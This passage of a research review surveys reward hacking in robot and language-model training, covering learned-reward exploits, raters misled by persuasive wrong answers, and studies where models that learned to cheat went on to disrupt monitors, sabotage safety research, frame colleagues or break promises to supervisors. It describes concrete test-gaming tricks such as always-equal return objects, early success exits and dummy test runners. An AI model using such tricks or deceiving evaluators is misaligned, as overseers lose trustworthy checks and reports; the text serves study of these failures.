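Both outcomes become more common as the other failures become less common. The trained policies ended at about 27% success and 25% wrong-object failures, but the close match means little because the value 2 is only an illustration. The calculation is also simplified, since scores vary within each class and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores.

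Luo's team did a more careful calculation, reweighting each of the 512 starting rollouts by its own score and choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward that training had produced. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over the eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One reason for the difference is that training can create new behavior, while reweighting can only redistribute behavior the policy already had. The training algorithm also limited the size of each update instead of penalizing the total distance from the starting policy, so the formula only approximates the effect of training.

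A second starting policy, a "warm start" that had already had some training on learned rewards, provides more direct evidence. The team compared the same 512 test situations before and after five Robometer runs. In total, 302 rollouts changed from other failures to successes, and 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The exploit became more common mostly by replacing other failures, as the formula predicts.

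### Predictions made before training

The drawer explanation came after the Robometer drawer results, so it could have been fitted to them. Luo and colleagues therefore made predictions for a second task before training any policies on it. The simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. If someone swapped the cubes, it usually stacked whichever one now stood in the same place. Stacking the decoy therefore competed mainly with stacking the target, not with the many rollouts where the arm stacked nothing. Robometer also gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the arm used. These are its average scores when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target:

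| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

With the target in the first position and the decoy in the second, the decoy scored higher, 0.67 to 0.55. With the cubes swapped, the target scored higher, 0.73 to 0.52. In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the first position, but half of the training used a blue decoy, which Robometer scored below 0.2. The policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, and the combined scores across both decoys were higher for the target's position.

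| Arrangement | Prediction for decoy stacks | Before | After Robometer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the second and third arrangements, the success rate rose to 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's own success signal eliminated decoy stacks in all three arrangements, so Robometer's scores caused their increase in the first. Luo's team has since turned the comparison of averages into a check that engineers can run before training.

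The experiment also shows that applying the rule correctly requires knowing which behaviors compete. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all rollouts. Someone applying the drawer version of the rule would have predicted an increase in decoy stacks, but they disappeared. Predicting this required knowing that the policy was choosing between positions. Luo's team could see this by swapping two cubes, but it may be much harder to tell which behaviors compete in a policy with thousands of them.

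### Sycophancy and goblins

Shapira and colleagues derived the same condition for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. If every answer to a mistaken user either agrees or corrects the mistake, the average reward of agreeing answers is above the overall average exactly when it is above that of correcting answers. Weak optimization therefore makes a model more sycophantic on a question if the reward model gives agreeing answers the higher average score.

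The size of the effect also depends on how often the model initially agreed with the mistake. If agreeing answers score one point higher and $\beta$ is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 40% of the time, while one that almost always corrected the mistake, agreeing 1% of the time, ends up at only 2.7%.

The reward model learns the higher scores from comparisons, and they depend on how strongly people prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. Suppose raters compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They choose each of nine agreeing answers 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Overall, they choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. But in the standard model, a 60% preference is worth about +0.4 points and a 1% preference about −4.6, so the ten agreeing answers score about 0.1 points below the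 correction on average. A slight preference for agreement in most comparisons therefore doesn't guarantee a sycophantic reward model.

Shapira's team tested how often agreeing answers score higher in practice. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

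Shapira's team then tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Larger values of N produced more sycophancy on questions where agreement had the higher average score, and less on the others. This supports the theory, but choosing among finished answers is a milder test than training. The team also found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its predecessor, although that comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

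A reward can favor traits much more arbitrary than agreement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that the mentions appeared mainly in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

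The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI also compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. Shapira and colleagues recommend essentially the same comparison, but OpenAI made it after the habit had spread.

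OpenAI attributes the creature metaphors to a "reward signal" but doesn't specify whether it was a trained reward model. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes it as one. Either way, the metaphors tended to score well, so training made them more common.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused the model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. It retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins. OpenAI doesn't report whether the reward made answers worse in other ways.

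### When success falls

In the drawer experiment, success and the exploit increased together. The better-known pattern is overoptimization, where a policy keeps gaining reward while its real performance declines. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a more trusted score that the policy was not trained on.

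The exponential formula can produce both patterns. For the first drawer policy, successes scored slightly higher than wrong-object failures. For the warm start, wrong-object failures scored higher, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.63 for successes. The table extends the simplified calculation to stronger optimization for both.

| $1/\beta$ | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Warm start: success | Warm start: wrong object |
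|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| 6 | 52% | 35% | 45% | 49% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 25% | 75% |
| 50 | 84% | 16% | 4% | 96% |

At first the two policies behave alike, because good outcomes and wrong-object failures both replace low-scoring failures. Once few low-scoring failures are left, the higher-scoring of the two outcomes starts to replace the other. For the warm start, the higher-scoring outcome is opening the wrong drawer. With real scores, the result depends on which outcome has more of the very highest-scoring rollouts, which the class averages don't show.

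The warm start's actual training stopped early in this progression, when success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. Luo and colleagues reached the later stage by freezing the warm-start policy and training only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to turn into movements. With so few options, the selector could quickly concentrate on the highest-scoring ones.

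In two runs with GRPO, successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Selectors trained on the simulator's completion measure reached 54 and 58 successes with the same 24 patterns, so the set included patterns that worked.

Across 26 settings of this restricted kind, covering both tasks and two reward models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The predictions were only partial forecasts, because the team set the strength of optimization from the reward that each run had reached. Gentler optimization isn't a solution, since in the drawer runs it only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures.

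The two patterns call for different monitoring. An engineer who tracks real success will notice when it falls, but will miss an exploit that becomes more common while success is also rising. Detecting that exploit requires counting wrong-object failures separately.

Quality fell similarly in language models that interpret images, although the rewards were written rules instead of learned models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. As a 2-billion-parameter model trained on this reward, its reward rose, but a much larger model's ratings of its answers fell by about one point out of ten. A 32-billion-parameter model did better, but 55% of its answers were still rated worse than those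 it gave before reinforcement learning.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a general-purpose vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had completed an assembly task with a nut. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from these judgments rose steadily while the true success rate stayed at zero.

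This may be hard to escape partly because the reweighting formula multiplies the probability of each outcome, so an outcome that never occurs stays at zero however strong the optimization is. Real training can produce new behavior, but if a policy already earns the full reward for picking up the nut, training does little to push it toward anything else.

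## Human judgment: how it is fooled and what it costs

Human raters can judge only what they see and have time to check, and training can make a failure look like a success. They still seem a natural replacement for a faulty reward model, because they can judge tasks for which nobody has written a rule. They can also catch some failures just by watching. Anyone watching the simulated robot in the nut-assembly task could see that it had only picked up the nut.

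### The claw in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on the kind of comparison RLHF now uses for language models. A rater watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or said they couldn't be compared. The reward model and the policy trained together while the rater judged new clips. The instructions for the robot tasks told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip."

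OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the raters' only viewpoint. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI says this dealt with the problem but gives no success rates.

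The arm was almost certainly simulated. All the robot tasks in the paper ran in the MuJoCo simulator, and according to the blog post, the team tested the method on simulated robotics and Atari games. This is an inference, because the grasping task appears only in the post, which just calls the machine "a robot". People often retell the episode as a story about a physical robot, and Dharna and colleagues refer to "physical manipulation tasks" in their abstract. A physical robot could have used the same exploit, because a real claw can also hover in front of a real camera.

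The exploit works because a camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. A claw open 4.8 cm at a distance of 80 cm from the camera spans the same part of the image as a block 6 cm wide at 100 cm, although the claw is 20 cm short of the block. A second camera at the side would show the gap, because the claw can appear to be at the block in both images only where the two cameras' lines of sight to the block cross, which is at the block itself.

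Raters can't see motor torque in a video clip from any camera angle. The standard versions of these robot tasks penalize large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for this reason. A physical robot trained on raters' comparisons of clips could strain its motors without losing any reward, unless the engineers added a sensor reading to the score.

### Wrong answers that look right

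In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can mislead raters in the same way with text. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. The team could check the answers against those that several readers had settled on without a time limit, and the programs against an average of 34 unit tests per problem.

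The question-answering model was trained with either a general learned reward model or a task-specific one. The programming model was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Wen's team chose this check to imitate human raters, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Raters then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. The 35 raters for the stories had three minutes per answer. The ten raters for the programs, students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

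| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. They still used the full three minutes for the stories, spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds compared with 540), and wrote slightly more tests.

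After training, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented statistics and quotations, and it contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater could easily find its error.

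Wen's team trained the policies on substitutes for human judgment, not on rewards from the raters, but the exploits the policies learned also worked on people. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

The team also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method detected them almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on this one.

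### Whether ordinary training would do this

Wen's team presented the result as a side effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, based on an inspection of the code. During training, the software cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

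Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both networks the full story, using a newer language model and allowing step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original training.

When they kept the newer model but again cut the stories short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking in that run either, meaning that the reward didn't rise while accuracy fell. That definition is narrow because it leaves out cases where arguments become more persuasive while accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Wen's team found.

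In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team says that many developers without the resources of the largest laboratories also cut texts short, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to read it. The second point has some merit. A 5,000-token story is about 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the raters had three minutes. But a reward model that never receives the story is a more extreme case than a rater in a hurry, and the team didn't mention this part of the design in the original paper.

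The critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this size. It doesn't overturn the measurements of the raters, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

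*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Raters may also simply like a wrong answer. As an example of sycophancy, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 GPT-4o update that validated users' grandiose claims.

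*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, calls the general problem deceptive inflation, where a policy's performance looks better than it is because training rewarded what raters observed. For example, suppose raters believe that when a claw covers an object in the image, there is a 95% chance the claw is holding it. They will rate the image highly, even if the current policy always hovers the claw without grasping the object. The paper explores correcting for this by modeling raters' beliefs, which requires knowing what those beliefs are.

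### What a second look can settle

The claw's exploit depended on one missing measurement, the distance between the claw and the object. A second camera or a sensor in the gripper can supply it. Raters need no new skill to use either, and the same equipment works for every later rollout.

Wen's raters had the story on the screen and could run the program on any input, but they lacked the time to read the whole story and the skill to think of inputs on which the program would fail. A second rater with the same limits might well accept the same wrong answer. Wen and colleagues list several ways for language models to help raters, such as writing test cases or criticizing an answer, but note that researchers have seldom tested these on subtle, misleading errors.

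With both robots and text, a measurement helps when the task has a definite outcome that someone knows how to measure. The benchmark's 34 tests per problem check a program roughly as a second camera checks a robot's claw, and a computer runs them in moments. But no sensor reading can fully determine whether a robot has folded a shirt neatly. Long arguments and large programs often lack a definite, measurable outcome too, so checking them takes more expertise as the models improve.

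### What human feedback costs

Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons to nearly match training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. At the US minimum wage, about 5,000 of those would have cost $36, compared with $25 for computing in the same run.

With a physical robot, the robot's time would cost far more than the rater's. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour, but according to OpenAI it also used about 70 hours of simulated experience. The simulator ran much faster than real time, whereas a physical robot would need almost three days of continuous backflips.

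Methods for physical robots therefore get more information from people in fewer attempts. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot learn and takes over when it is about to go wrong. Wan and colleagues report that it reaches near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which its developers compared with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks, starts from 20 demonstrations per task and then also relies on an operator's corrections. Amin and colleagues combine demonstrations and corrections with success labels.

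A correction is more useful than a comparison because it shows the policy what to do in the situation where it was failing, and it can prevent damage. But an operator who must be ready to take over is busy for as long as the robot runs. Some methods reduce this workload by letting the robot request help. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a fixed limit on interventions.

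Physical robots can also learn from very few labels. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) used 25 to 75 success labels per training run on a physical arm.

| Training | Human feedback | Experience or time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task | Under an hour of rating |
| Christiano and colleagues: backflip | 900 comparisons | About 70 simulated hours |
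| Singh and colleagues: physical arm | 25–75 success labels per run | 1–4 robot hours |
| HIL-SERL: physical arms | Demonstrations and corrections | A few robot hours |
| Wen and colleagues: general reward model for text | 38,716 comparisons | No robot |

The language model experiment was a small academic one, but it used 38,716 comparisons, about 55 times the 700 used for a simulated robot. They came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt and pick the better of two answers. Wen's team gives one minute as an example of how little time these users spend on a comparison. At that rate, the comparisons would take about 645 hours. A general reward model needs more comparisons partly because it has to cover any prompt a user might write, while the robot's reward covers one task. Once trained, though, the reward model can score millions of answers without further human work.

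### Availability and credibility

Wan and colleagues describe this trade-off with two properties of a verifier. Availability is how few resources a verdict takes, how early in the rollout it arrives and how often the training software can get one. Credibility is how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task. They find that credibility falls as availability rises across the robot verifiers in their survey.

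| Source of the verdict | Availability | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Expensive and infrequent | Closest to the intended task, though sometimes inconsistent |
| A written rule | Cheap once the robot's state is known | High if the rule and the state estimate are right |
| A learned model | Cheap, and can score every frame | Depends on what its training data covered |
| The policy's own signals, such as its uncertainty | Almost free | Indirect, because they describe the policy and not the task |

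The pattern is a judgment about the literature rather than a measured curve, and it has exceptions. Goal conditions in a simulator, for example, take little effort to evaluate and are exact about the positions they check.

Whether a person belongs at the top of the credibility scale also depends on the task. It makes sense for robots, because most people can tell whether a box is folded. But Wen's raters accepted as many as 70% of the wrong answers after the language model was trained, so their verdicts were weak evidence of correctness. Their credibility also fell during the model's training, although the raters and their instructions stayed the same. Wan and colleagues note that robotics researchers usually treat a person's label as the reference and seldom report how often it is wrong.

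How reliable a score must be depends on how engineers use it. If they use it to choose among existing recordings, occasional errors mostly average out, but if they train a policy on it, a single kind of failure that scores well may spoil the result.

### How many rollouts someone has to watch

Engineers often can't afford human verdicts during training, but they can still watch a sample of rollouts afterward. If an exploit occurs in a fraction $p$ of rollouts, the chance that $n$ independent rollouts include at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach 95%, the sample needs

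$n \ge \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

rollouts. The table assumes that a robot takes one minute per rollout and that a person takes 558 seconds to review a program, as Wen's raters did.

| Exploit rate | Rollouts needed | Robot time | Time to review as many programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 46 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours | 464 hours |

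A language model can write 299 programs in minutes, so almost all the time needed is the reviewer's. With a robot, running the rollouts takes up most of the time, because a person can often see at a glance whether the right drawer is open.

Many robot evaluations are much smaller than this. One listed by Wan and colleagues uses 20 physical episodes per task, which gives only an 18% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1% of episodes. By contrast, each training run in the drawer experiment used 5,040 rollouts, so an exploit that common would occur about 50 times, and training would reinforce it each time it scored well.

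The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every exploit they see. If they accept 47.9% of failures, as Wen's raters did with programs after training, the sample needed to catch a 1% exploit grows from 299 to 574 programs, or 89 hours of review. If an exploit fools reviewers every time, as the claw might with a single camera, no sample is large enough. Reviewers will also miss any exploit that the test conditions rule out, such as opening the wrong drawer when the cabinet has only one.

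Seeing an exploit once is also much easier than showing that training made it more common. Engineers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% of rollouts, at the usual 5% significance level, need about 2,300 rollouts from before training and as many from after it. Collecting them would take a robot 77 hours.

### Asking about the highest-scoring rollouts

These numbers apply to random samples. Singh's team needed far fewer labels because they asked about the images most likely to reveal an exploit.

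They started with example images of the finished task and trained a classifier to estimate the probability $p$ that an image shows success. The reward was $\ln p$. To keep the policy from exploiting the classifier's errors, the team worked as follows:

1. The robot practices for a fixed number of steps, with rewards from the classifier.
2. The software finds the image since the last query that the classifier rates most likely to be a success.
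3. A person labels that image a success or a failure.
4. The classifier trains on the new label, and practice resumes.

Suppose the classifier gives a real success a probability of 0.6 and a failure 0.9. The rewards are −0.51 and −0.11, so training favors the failure. The software will also show the image of that failure to the person. If the correction lowers the failure's probability to 0.05, its reward falls to −3.0, and training favors the real success.

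A more common strategy is to ask about the images on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. Asking about uncertain images improves the classifier in general, but a policy exploits only false positives, which are among the images the classifier rates as successes. Christiano and colleagues used a version of the uncertainty strategy, choosing the pairs of clips on which several reward networks disagreed most, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. This method can also miss an exploit if all the networks give it a high score.

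The final version of Singh's method also used the robot's unlabeled images as examples of failure, since the labeled ones made up only about 0.1% of its experience. With one to four hours of practice per task, the arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object. At five seconds per label, even 75 labels take only about six minutes.

The timing of the comparisons also matters. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting them all at the start of training, using a program in place of the human rater. In Pong, some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The early clips came from a nearly random player and contained no such rallies, so the reward network had never learned how to rate them.

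Asking a person for labels during training doesn't help if the person can't recognize the failure. Singh's software showed people images from the robot's own camera, so they could have labeled a claw hovering in front of an object as a success, and the classifier would then have learned the mistake. The method would probably be harder to use with long answers from a language model. The highest-scoring wrong answers are likely to be the most convincing, and a reviewer working at the pace of Wen's raters would need almost 12 hours to check 75 programs.

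## Whether a rewarded exploit changes other behavior

Goblin metaphors spread well beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged them. They were harmless, but a policy that learns to cheat on unit tests might also look for exploits in tasks it never trained on, or misbehave where there is no reward to gain, for example by framing a colleague. There is good evidence that cheating on one task spreads to other tasks. The evidence that it leads to other misconduct is mixed and comes only from language models.

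### From one exploit to others

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to reach a target number using each of the given numbers once. The models could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. They could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number they could reach, or rewriting the test so that any answer passed. A second check, not used in training, compared each answer with the original puzzle.

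In experiments by Khalifa's team, six of eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The team then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. It had kept every solution that passed the test, a common practice, and about 1.2% of them cheated. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning taught some of the six to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated in 96% of its attempts. Llama-3.1-8B still did not learn to cheat. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the same effect in other tasks, where a model cheated more after it was fine-tuned on a cheating model's outputs.

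Khalifa's team next tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. The models hard-coded the outputs of the visible tests, a different exploit from the ones they had used on the puzzles. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, cheating solutions rose from 4% to 41% of those that passed the visible tests. In Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% only after reinforcement learning, so the rewards mattered as well as the fine-tuning examples.

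These shares would also rise if honest solutions became rarer. But Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have to produce about 94% fewer honest solutions for that alone to explain its rise from 4% to 41%.

Cheating can also spread between very different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

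Some of this transfer could reflect greater skill at finding loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a model trained on historical regulations and then tested on invented ones. At its best checkpoint, it found a share of the loopholes over 15 percentage points higher than models trained directly on the invented regulations did. The model may have become better at finding loopholes, more prone to use them, or both.

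EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures a model's skill at finding exploits separately from its readiness to use them unprompted. The team fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit in coding problems and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed about the same skill, each finding about 35% of the new ones. Only GPT-OSS had become much readier to use them without being asked, doing so in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

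EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning because, under reinforcement learning, smaller Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at the task with bugs that a weak test had missed.

### From exploits to other misconduct

The best-known evidence of wider effects comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding environments from the company's production training. The models first learned about possible exploits from the prompt or from synthetic documents, such as invented articles, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for using these exploits. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes three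 of the exploits. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a settings file that changed the test report to a pass.

The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in unrelated tests, where they cooperated with malicious users, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research. According to Rogero, training with human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested such a model only in casual chats could easily conclude that the safety training had worked.

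Golechha's team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. The table shows how often the two models that learned to cheat from synthetic documents misbehaved afterward, with two training runs for each model.

| Model | General questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
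| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misconduct is in one test, so "broad misalignment" would overstate the result. The documents may also account for some of it, because they made Olmo 32B score worse even before reinforcement learning. Olmo 32B still ended up significantly worse than a control that went through the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. The difference is less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control also got slightly worse. Two GPT-OSS models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, never learned to cheat from the documents alone. GPT-OSS-120B did learn to cheat when the prompt also described the exploits, but its overall misconduct score fell.

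Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of exploitable coding tasks, with no documents or hints. Both models learned to cheat, sometimes inventively. GPT-OSS, for example, replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated more in new environments, though often only when an exploit was easy to find. But their scores on MacDiarmid's six misconduct tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training.

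Yudelson and Ivanov also summarize an experiment with milder exploits, in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented conversations where an assistant games its task. The tasks often had nothing to do with computers. The models then cheated in new and more serious ways, but only some also misbehaved in other respects.

Anthropic's models, training environments and hints all differed from Yudelson and Ivanov's, so comparing the experiments can't establish why their results differed. The null result does show that a model can cheat habitually without becoming generally malicious.

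### Models that favor the grader

A model that cheats may have learned particular tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards and do that. Researchers often can't tell which from its behavior alone.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that score an agent on both a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a shortcut crosses a square where the agent loses points only if a supervisor is present. After reinforcement learning, two of three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model reached about +25 on the visible reward and +10 on the hidden measure. The untrained model showed no such gap.

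Larger models that Çağatan and Zhao tested without this training took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, perhaps because they were just heading for the goal. The trained model's behavior may therefore not show that it had learned to misbehave when nobody was watching. Good scores can also be misleading. One model did well in a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown square for something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao did not test whether the trained habits carried over to coding or tool use.

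In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change what a model believes about its grader and measure whether its behavior follows. They fine-tune one copy of the model on synthetic documents in which the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents include both preferences because a helpful model told only that the grader prefers one coding style might infer that users prefer it too.

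They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
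|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Højmark's team make most of their comparisons in log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$ for a rate $R$, so that rates near 0% or 100% remain comparable with others. On this scale the gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, which means that changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later.

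The late checkpoint had already broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. So the belief that the grader rewards honesty was mainly what changed its behavior, by making it honest. That kind of honesty depends on what the model believes the grader rewards.

The team found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, and relative to an invented EU law. The balance among those other three changed little, so later checkpoints weren't just more responsive to documents in general.

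Rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 that cheated by editing test files. In a test of coding style, the cheating GPT-OSS model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The cheating Kimi model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned test files, so the cheating models had learned something broader than that exploit.

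This is the strongest evidence that rewarded exploits change a model's general behavior. However, the o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the increase was less clear on more realistic coding exercises. The team also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times before the method worked reliably.

The result is consistent with Yudelson and Ivanov's. Their models also sought reward more than before, mainly where it was easy to guess what would score well, and behaved normally where there was no obvious reward. A model like this could pass a test for malice and still break a promise when it predicts that the grader will reward finishing the task.

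### Why one exploit might shift the rest

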